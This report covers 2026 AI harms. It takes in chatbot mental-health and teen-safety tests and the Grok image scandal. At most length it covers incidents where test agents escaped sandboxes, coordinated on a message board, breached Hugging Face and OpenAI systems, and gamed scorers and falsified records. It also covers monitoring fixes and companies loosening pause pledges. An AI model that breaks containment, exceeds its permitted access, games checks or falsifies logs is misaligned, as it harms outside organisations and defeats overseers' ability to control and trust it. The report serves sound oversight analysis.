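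These small percentages represent a lot of people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. If the October shares still applied, about 1.35 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 630,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, with some people in both groups. The figures don't mean that ChatGPT caused the distress, since people may turn to it because they are already unwell.

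Such rare signs are hard to count. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would make up two-thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%. Missed cases would lower the estimate. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

The improvement is probably real, since automated tests, clinicians' judgments and real traffic all show it. Its size is less certain, because the clinicians came from a network OpenAI built and agreed with each other on whether an answer was desirable only 71–77% of the time. A score of 97% therefore means the model follows OpenAI's definition of a good answer, which a sizeable minority of clinicians might dispute in any given case.

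OpenAI also reports a 65% reduction in bad answers in real use, but not how many remain. At its estimated rate, a billion messages would include 500,000 with signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The model would give 5,000 bad answers if it mishandled 1% of those messages and 50,000 if it mishandled 10%, and both are compatible with a 65% reduction.

### An outside test of the teen version

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) promised stronger protections by default, more parental alerts and a chatbot that wouldn't encourage emotional dependence or imply that it had feelings. Common Sense Media had already tested ChatGPT on teen accounts that summer, so it repeated its prompts after the launch.

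Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports the results of more than 4,000 prompts. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of its 390 distinct mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers checked what ChatGPT offered on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of answers to the 201 prompts that | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| Named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
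| Referred the teenager to a specific kind of professional | 68% | 58% |
| Gave any crisis or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| Used urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |
| Encouraged the teenager to tell a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall in hotline referrals, from about 66 answers to 46, is larger than chance would usually produce (p ≈ 0.03, treating the two sets of answers as independent). The fall from 77% to 74% could easily be chance. As Common Sense Media acknowledges, OpenAI may also have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings may not have caused either fall. Common Sense Media also didn't measure how closely its reviewers agreed.

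The average also covers large differences between topics. The share of answers that named a hotline fell from 63% to 3% for depression prompts and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm prompts, but rose from 4% to 58% for substance use prompts. ChatGPT also gave crisis resources for 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which needed them. Before the launch, almost every answer to a serious prompt contained a follow-up question, such as whether the teenager was feeling faint, and afterwards 13% did.

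ChatGPT was much better at withholding harmful content. It generally didn't provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food, and it refused all explicit requests for romantic or sexual role-play. Clinicians judged much of its crisis advice sound. In August 2025, by contrast, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate had classed more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT answers as dangerous, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave alarming advice on drugs, eating disorders to researchers*. The two groups used different prompts and standards, so their results don't show exactly how much ChatGPT improved, but the improvement seems substantial.

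The parental alerts are harder to judge. Testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour, but received no alerts. In weeks of broader testing they received four, one three days after the first serious disclosure. Common Sense Media infers that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is.

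OpenAI disputes this, saying in Marketplace's *ChatGPT for Teens' safeguards don't work, risk assessment finds* (2026) that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were active. The company told Common Sense Media that alerts become available about three hours after a parent and child link their accounts. That delay would explain the pattern just as well, because the accounts that did produce alerts had been in use for weeks. Common Sense Media replies that some of the new accounts had been linked for more than three hours, but it doesn't give the number, which could largely settle the dispute. Either way, a parent who linked an account because of a crisis could have relied on alerts that weren't yet working, and OpenAI added the delay to its help page only after the test.

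The age estimation test had a clearer result. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then spent seven days discussing puberty, middle school and summer camp in about 1,000 prompts. They also said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged that age in its answers, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version. A week may be too short for some of the signals OpenAI uses, but an explicit statement of age should at least trigger a check.

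ChatGPT also continued to sound like a friend. When a tester wrote that friends thought they talked to it too much, it still replied, as it had before the launch, "You don't have to stop talking to me". This is harder to fix than a missing hotline, since warmth can help a distressed teenager keep talking long enough to accept a referral. But that reply seems a poor one to give a teenager whose friends are worried about how much they talk to ChatGPT.

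Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18, mainly because the chatbot fell short of the organisation's own 95% standard for crisis referrals. A reader who cares more about whether ChatGPT gives out dangerous instructions could reasonably rate the risk lower. Common Sense Media advocates for online safety, which may make it a strict judge. The OpenAI Foundation also partly funds its institute.

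Other products have these problems too. Common Sense Media's *Youth AI Safety Institute* lists earlier ratings of "unacceptable" for xAI's Grok and "moderate" for Anthropic's Claude. Common Sense Media also rated Meta AI unacceptable and Google's Gemini high-risk.

### Grok and sexual images of real people

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok to alter photographs of real people, often to put them in bikinis or remove their clothes. Grok posted many of the results publicly, including some that showed minors.

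The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated from a sample of 20,000 Grok images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Center is an advocacy group, and its estimate depends on its judgement of what is sexualised and who looks under age. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, Grok would have produced about 300,000 sexualised images.

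Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. His statement doesn't answer the wider complaint, because an image can sexualise a child without showing the child naked. xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced that it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations.

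Many users openly asked for people in uploaded photographs to be undressed, and xAI could have refused these requests from the start. The difficulty of detecting subtle distress therefore had little to do with this failure. A rule against editing real people's clothing would also block some innocent requests, such as trying on a swimsuit before buying it, but this is a small drawback.

### Why cause is hard to establish

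The best-known case of a death linked to a chatbot is that of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025 at 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT gave him detailed instructions and that the company put profit ahead of safety. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that OpenAI denies ChatGPT caused his death and attributes it at least partly to his misuse of the product. The company also says he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11 and told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help had ignored him. The family's lawyer called this response disturbing and accused OpenAI of finding fault with everyone else.

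Orlins summarises some of the numbers from both sides in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, a newsletter critical of OpenAI. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Both claims could be true, in which case detection worked many times but the response didn't change when referrals had no visible effect.

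Mathias Habib died in April 2026 at the age of 15. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that his parents allege his conversations with ChatGPT about Stoicism turned into months of discussion that presented suicide favourably. They say that he had no history of mental illness, that 23 days before he died he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life, and that nobody alerted them. According to the family, police identified the conversations as a contributing factor. No court has ruled on these claims.

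Chat logs can show what a user and a chatbot wrote, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. Many people who confide in chatbots are already at risk, and may have an illness, a family conflict and a new medication all at once. Lawsuits rarely result when a chatbot persuades someone to seek help.

The number of users also makes it hard to tell whether a chatbot affects suicide rates. Suppose a billion users had a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 a year, which is close to the world average. About 90,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many would have used it shortly before. If the chatbot raised or lowered the rate by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 900 deaths a year, a change that would be almost impossible to detect by counting deaths.

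Statistics can help only partly with a single death. If using a chatbot in a certain way multiplies the risk of suicide by R, the share of deaths among such users that would not otherwise have occurred is

(R − 1) / R

If using a chatbot raised people's risk of suicide by half, a third of suicides among users would be attributable to it. That share would exceed a half only if chatbot use more than doubled the risk. Civil courts usually ask whether a product more probably than not contributed to a death, so even if a chatbot caused many deaths, statistics alone might not be enough to hold it responsible for any one of them. The details of a case can be more convincing than the average, particularly if the chatbot encouraged a plan or supplied a missing instruction. How much chatbots affect the risk of suicide is unknown. Companies could help to estimate the effects of their safeguards by introducing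 them to randomly chosen groups of users at different times and comparing how many seek help.

### What the states allege

State lawsuits can partly avoid this problem. Under consumer protection law, a state can argue that a company misled the public about safety without having to prove what caused a particular death.

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI over safety risks, according to Los Angeles Times' *'People are getting hurt'* (2026). *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that the attorneys general of eight more states each sued in their own state courts on 14 October. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) lists the states as Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight states allege that ChatGPT encouraged self-harm, reinforced delusions,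 gave harmful medical advice and helped people plan violence. They want penalties, damages, changes to the product and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Texas has filed a similar suit. California's suit, filed in November, concerns the testing of AI agents.

OpenAI replies that it has built protections for children and continues to improve them. In FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*, it also calls for industry-wide standards. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* notes that all the allegations in the eight suits may predate the teen version. That could weaken the case for new restrictions, but it wouldn't excuse earlier deception if the states can prove it. The states have not yet proved any of their allegations in court.

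A jury has reached a finding against Meta, but it concerned social media rather than chatbots. In March 2026, jurors in Santa Fe decided that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law. Prokop (2026), in *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case*, reports that they found the company liable on two counts, misrepresenting the safety of its platforms and "unconscionable practices". They imposed the maximum penalty on each count for 37,500 users:

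2 × $5,000 × 37,500 = $375 million

Meta disagreed with the verdict and said it would appeal. The case shows that a state can win against a technology company on this legal theory. But the evidence included internal Meta documents and testimony from former employees about Facebook and Instagram, and it doesn't establish whether OpenAI misled anyone about ChatGPT.

### Why this harm lies outside the frameworks

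The companies' frameworks for catastrophic risk largely leave out harm to ordinary users, partly because it happens one case at a time. Another reason is that the frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, and a chatbot needs no unusual ability to flatter someone or keep a lonely teenager talking. A weaker model may be worse for a vulnerable user than a stronger one if its manner is warmer.

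A separate process therefore makes sense. It should resemble product safety more than weapons control, with constant monitoring, quick changes and recalls. OpenAI already does some of this. It added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models in October 2025, and has begun to publish results for under-18 users in its system cards. But OpenAI did not say in either announcement how badly a model would have to do before it delayed the model's release.

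Companies also have a commercial reason to hesitate before setting such a limit. The qualities that keep people talking to a chatbot, such as warmth, memory and agreement, can also make some of them dependent on it. Lawsuits give companies a reason to set one, because these harms have identifiable victims who can sue, but the lawsuits come only after someone has been hurt.

Harm to users is more common than catastrophe and easier to measure, so it would be a good place for AI companies to start setting numerical limits. OpenAI already measures how often its model mishandles conversations about suicide, and could publish that rate along with the highest rate it would accept in a new model.

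## Keeping AI agents contained inside the companies

AI agents can do harm months before release because companies train and test them by letting them act. For example, evaluators have to let an agent try to break into computers to find out whether it can.

Companies have to switch off some safeguards when they test an agent, since refusals would hide what it can do. A company's least restrained model is therefore often one it hasn't finished testing.

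The sandbox should make this safe, but it is rarely sealed completely. Agents may need software or data from other systems, and every connection is a possible way out. Small weaknesses also matter more when many agents are looking for them. In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in one set of experiments, according to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Suppose that each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. The chance that at least one succeeds is

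1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86

If the agents can communicate, one discovery may be enough for all of them.

### Three protections

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes three protections for keeping agents contained. Security measures restrict what agents can access, which limits the damage they can do, whatever they attempt. Alignment training teaches agents to stay within their task, so that fewer of them try to escape containment. Monitoring lets people see what agents do and step in when the other measures fail.

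Restricting an agent's access can work even if the agent misbehaves, but engineers have to find the weaknesses in the restrictions before the agent does. Training the agent to behave well helps in places that engineers forgot to close off, though it only makes misbehaviour rarer. Monitoring can catch failures of both if it covers the right systems and somebody acts on the alerts. OpenAI lists alignment tests and close monitoring as the main measures for models that have moved from research into internal deployment.

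### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had reduced the models' refusals and run them without the classifiers that protect its public products.

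Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a way to leave a request for help where other agents could read it. More than 50 agents joined this improvised message board within a few hours, and agents also found a way onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that by 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face.

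The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained login credentials and some internal data. In the process, they broke into an application belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company.

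Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't yet know that the agents were its own. By then the agents were also attacking OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets. These included credentials for the tool OpenAI's security staff used to watch for intrusions.

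An alert on 19 July finally led OpenAI to investigate. It connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day, when it contacted Hugging Face to have some credentials revoked and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

### The warnings OpenAI missed

The July attack wasn't the agents' first escape. The table draws on Axios and on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

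| Date | Warning | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the problem in early July didn't know about the board or understand its importance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity | On-call staff decided that the test could continue |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocked out a shared internal service | Security staff closed a known weakness, rebuilt the service and let the tests resume |
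| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in | OpenAI made the connection four days later, after an alert about its own network |

On the first three occasions, someone at OpenAI had evidence that the agents were operating outside their permitted limits, but the people who could have stopped the tests didn't have all the information. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its longer technical report, which Axios quotes, uses the milder "could have".

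OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the tests that led to the attack, although it already monitored many of its frontier training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents. It had concentrated on what it considered the riskiest work, which is a sensible way to start, but that work surely included a test in which a model refuses less and is told to hack things. OpenAI could have monitored the agents and still reduced their refusals to measure their full ability.

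OpenAI later tested how much the missing safeguards might have helped. It found that in ExploitGym, a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software. In the example of 20,000 agents, a hundredfold reduction would cut the chance of at least one escape in one test from 86% to about 2%. A company that ran 50 tests of that size would have a 63% chance of at least one escape, so it would still need a sandbox and someone watching the agents.

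### Why the agents did it

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Most had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating, but expected the scorer to check how they got it. The version OpenAI was running didn't check this, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

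Impossible tasks seem to have been an important trigger. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI's training may have made the problem worse. During a run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and other shortcuts, and OpenAI's scoring sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward. Nobody intended to train agents to do this, but a scorer that checks only the result can't detect whether an agent cheated to get it.

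More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack joined it, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Other findings can be read as reassuring, since the agents had a narrow goal, showed no sign of wanting to hurt anyone, and sometimes objected to one another's plans, and a few refused to take part. But if wanting to pass a test is enough to produce an intrusion on this scale, a harmless goal offers little protection.

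The agents also falsified parts of their own records. Wijk and colleagues found false entries in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The changes were small. Where agents explained their interest in altering records, they meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but investigators rely on the same records.

The outside investigation was narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment, and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. The investigation did not cover the escapes during training, the attack on OpenAI's own network or the planned fixes. The researchers could therefore check what the agents did far better than why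 OpenAI took so long to notice.

One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and possibly the last one. OpenAI also calls it a warning shot. Whether it counts as one depends on what companies did next and whether OpenAI was unusually careless.

### Incidents at other companies

Other companies had the same problem as OpenAI. In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had hacked real systems during testing before release. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries* also lists Google DeepMind among the companies whose models caused breaches in 2026. The companies haven't disclosed these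 cases in equal detail, so it is hard to say whose were worst. But it is difficult to blame similar failures at several companies on a single careless team.

Anthropic has claimed that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that led OpenAI to pause some of its training, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). This claim is hard to accept without more evidence, because Anthropic had disclosed its own breaches less than three weeks earlier. In Anthropic's defence, an agent that attacks a real system because somebody set up the test badly is a different problem from one that breaks out of a closed environment, though the organisation attacked may not care about the difference.

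OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unapproved actions while trying to get into a simulated network in tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. In one, it reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The institute says a possible cause is that it hadn't told the agents explicitly what they could and couldn't do on the internet. Clearer instructions might well have helped, but a human tester would normally know not to use a stranger's credentials.

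Some of OpenAI's other incidents went on for weeks. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that agents using 3,700 names posted 18,000 messages on a German website over six weeks. They exchanged test answers and discussed getting around their restrictions. When the site's administrator began deleting the pages in June, one agent made a backup. OpenAI has acknowledged the case and calls it misalignment, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

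OpenAI's models also disrupted an Australian government website and accessed information from the websites of the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission during training and evaluation. Reading a public website is much less serious than breaking into Hugging Face, but in all these cases OpenAI's experiments involved people outside the company who hadn't agreed to take part and who sometimes had to clean up afterwards.

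METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers broke out of test environments, acted against their users' intentions or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Only some of these were escapes, and the total leaves out any incidents that no one noticed or that companies didn't disclose.

### What OpenAI changed

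OpenAI now trains its frontier models without access to the live internet. Agents practise browsing in what the company calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages, and can communicate only with authorised agents. OpenAI has also redesigned its research network so that one compromised system shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or other parts of the company.

Cutting off internet access during training is probably the most important change, because an agent that can't reach outsiders can't hurt them. The drawback is that customers will use many of these agents on the live web, so an agent may not encounter real websites until its main training is over. This moves some of the risk from training to internal deployment. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep the restriction until better safeguards justify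 loosening it, but that it hasn't said what those safeguards would be.

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring to the kind of test that led to the July attack. Monitoring now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use of tools. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the agents it watches, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. A competitor that skipped monitoring could run about a fifth more agents for the same money, which is a good reason not to leave monitoring entirely up to each company.

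The rules for responding to alerts are also stricter. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false, and should otherwise pause the activity. On 27 June, on-call staff could let a suspicious test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, they would need evidence that nothing was wrong.

In November, OpenAI described two faster ways to stop an agent. Work should stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and research systems can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

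Finally, OpenAI is trying to make agents less likely to try to break out. It is expanding the scoring that rewards an agent for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely, and training agents to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. These changes address the causes of the July attack more directly than a stronger sandbox does. Astra's lower rate of serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks suggests training can help, but those tasks were much more ordinary than an impossible hacking challenge.

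### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI had already removed live internet access from frontier training when an agent got around the restriction on 20 September. The agent couldn't find the answer to a search task and sent at least 20 questions to an outside chatbot, including "What is the capital of France". The known harm was trivial, but the escape was a useful test of the new protections because OpenAI hadn't planned it.

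The access restrictions failed, and so did training, even though the reward signal for this run already penalised such behaviour. Monitoring worked, raising an alert within 15 minutes that a person started reviewing three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the run was expected to stop automatically but didn't, which left staff confused about whether it should have stopped. Someone stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the reviewer had acknowledged the alert. OpenAI admitted that its safety case had assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The first assumption was wrong, though monitoring did detect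 the access.

This was still far better than the summer, when 54 days passed between the agents' first unauthorised internet access, on 26 May, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover the Hugging Face attack. The September episode seems to have lasted about three hours from escape to shutdown. But that would have been too long if the agent had been doing something dangerous. In July, dozens of agents had joined the message board within a few hours.

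The 35-second shutdown wouldn't have solved this problem by itself, because the delay came before anyone gave the command. An automatic stop would have, but OpenAI thought it had one in September. The sensible way to test the new one is to stage escapes without warning the staff on duty and measure how long the agent keeps running.

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, judges that the upgrades made after the July attack were insufficient. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Hindustan Times that the big question was whether OpenAI would find the root cause or "slap a Band-Aid on this". OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models, abandoned the affected model's training and added blocking at two independent layers. It then had teams of agents built on its best hacking models attack its own research environments.

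According to OpenAI's statement in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. But they found ways to break out of the virtual machines meant to confine them and to communicate without permission. OpenAI used the findings to strengthen its defences and resumed frontier training on 1 October. It now reserves computing power for continuous attacks of this kind. The method is sound, but an attacker built on today's models may miss a weakness that a more capable model would find.

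OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have caught the July attack. It reports that when it replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already used its review of the attack to make its monitoring better at detecting the same kinds of behaviour, so the replay was an easier test than a new attack would be. An alert also might not have been enough, as the events of 27 June showed.

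The September escape is better evidence, because OpenAI didn't know in advance what the agent would do. But it is only one case, and any escapes that the monitors missed wouldn't be counted. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that agents will stay in their test environments, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to prevent more incidents. Until that changes, the safety of people outside a company depends heavily on how quickly the company notices an escape and whether somebody is willing to stop the run.

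## What companies did when their own rules applied

The hardest safety promise for an AI company to keep is a promise to stop, because the company loses time and money while its rivals continue.

### The pause pledge and what replaced it

Anthropic made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023. It said it would temporarily pause training more powerful models if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, according to the original wording quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. OpenAI's first framework, published that December, also limited development and deployment based on a model's risk level, according to the summary in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies.

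Anthropic loosened smaller rules before it dropped the pledge. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that in March 2025 the company gave up a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model under its new security standard, Anthropic removed all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard had to protect against. It argued that the biological threat it had in mind required many people to use an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is plausible, but the timing invites the suspicion that the deadline influenced it.

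Anthropic removed the pledge itself in February 2026, in version 3.0 of the policy. It explains there that earlier versions had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. In a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. It admits in the new policy that the situation it fears had not yet arisen.

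Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The table summarises the July 2026 version, 3.4. The last row covers what remains.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
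| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety | Match or exceed their protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A careless competitor is close behind, or Anthropic can't tell | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

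The last situation is also the most likely, since several companies are close together and none can see much of the others' safeguards. A model counts as "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. A model that could help a novice make a weapon wouldn't qualify on that basis alone. For that danger, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its present safeguards, but it doesn't promise to stop if they prove too weak.

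The research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI) points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguard. But Anthropic calls the goals in its new safety roadmap "not hard commitments", and GovAI's first reaction to the policy was rather negative.

People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one side notes that an earlier account of such commitments presented them mainly as a route to regulation, with escape clauses. The other side replies that the same account included a promise to delay development if needed, and that nobody would naturally read that promise as carrying the condition "unless others don't". Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider the commitment broken, and asks why any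 other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic had always described the policy as a living document, so it was entitled to change it. But a pause pledge was supposed to withstand competitive pressure in particular. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who compared the old rule to tying oneself to the mast, which sailors do because they expect to want to get loose.

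### When it makes sense to stop alone

The argument against stopping alone is sometimes right. Let a be the risk that a company adds by continuing without adequate safeguards, b the extra risk to the world if a careless rival takes the lead, and q the probability that a pause hands the lead to that rival. A pause then reduces the total risk when

a > q × b

If continuing adds a 1% risk of catastrophe and a careless rival in the lead would add 5%, pausing is worthwhile as long as the chance of losing the lead to that rival is below 20%. A two-week pause would hardly affect who leads, but a year-long pause might well decide it. Anthropic's reasoning is therefore much stronger against a long pause than a short one, and it doesn't justify refusing to pause for two weeks to fix a known problem.

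The calculation also depends on each company's estimate of how careless its rivals are, and each company has an interest in a high estimate. If each of five companies believes it is more careful than the other four, all five will continue, and at least some of them will be wrong.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's framework has a different escape clause, which lets it lower its own requirements in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

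These conditions are better than none, and the public announcement would let critics object, but they still allow OpenAI to weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival's blocked 40%, OpenAI could go down to 41% and still be the more protective of the two. The condition on overall risk ought to prevent this, but once a poorly protected model is available to everyone, a second one may add little risk. A single reckless release could therefore lower the standard for every company with a similar clause, even though each could truthfully say it was safer than the worst. OpenAI didn't use the clause to justify releasing Astra, and instead defended the release by citing Astra's own safeguards.

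Google DeepMind and Meta have also qualified their commitments. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* warned that whether the company adopted its protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Semafor reports that the company's CEO has since joined Anthropic's in suggesting that no single company can slow down without help from regulators. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, promised to stop developing a model with critical risk. But it applied that label only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a rival could free Meta from the promise by releasing an equally capable model.

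Conditional promises can also raise standards. If every company promises to be as careful as the others, strict safeguards are stable once everyone has them, because no company gives up an advantage by keeping them, but lax safeguards are just as stable for the same reason. Whether an industry ends up with strict or lax safeguards depends largely on whether companies can verify their rivals' safeguards, which they mostly can't do at present.

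### The pauses and delays of 2026

Several companies slowed down in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. Most of what follows comes from OpenAI's August account of its pauses and from its *Path to Astra*. In the table, "rule" means the company's framework called for the step, "incident" means a failure prompted it, and "choice" means leaders seem to have decided on it without either.

| Step | Dates | Reason | Known cost |
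|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in research clusters | From late July, lifted task by task | Incident | "Great cost and delays" to research, by OpenAI's account |
| OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements | From 7 August; much of it still paused on 18 August | Rule | Delays to development and release |
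| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Incident | Two weeks of training |
| OpenAI held back its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | Incident, and concern about Astra | Not disclosed |
| OpenAI limited access to Astra's advanced cyber functions | From release in September | Rule | Lost or delayed sales |
| OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Incident | 11 days of training and testing |
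| OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Release planned for October | Test results and choice | One flagship release |
| Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Incident | Not disclosed |
| Meta delayed a Muse model | Disclosed by 15 September | Choice | Not disclosed |

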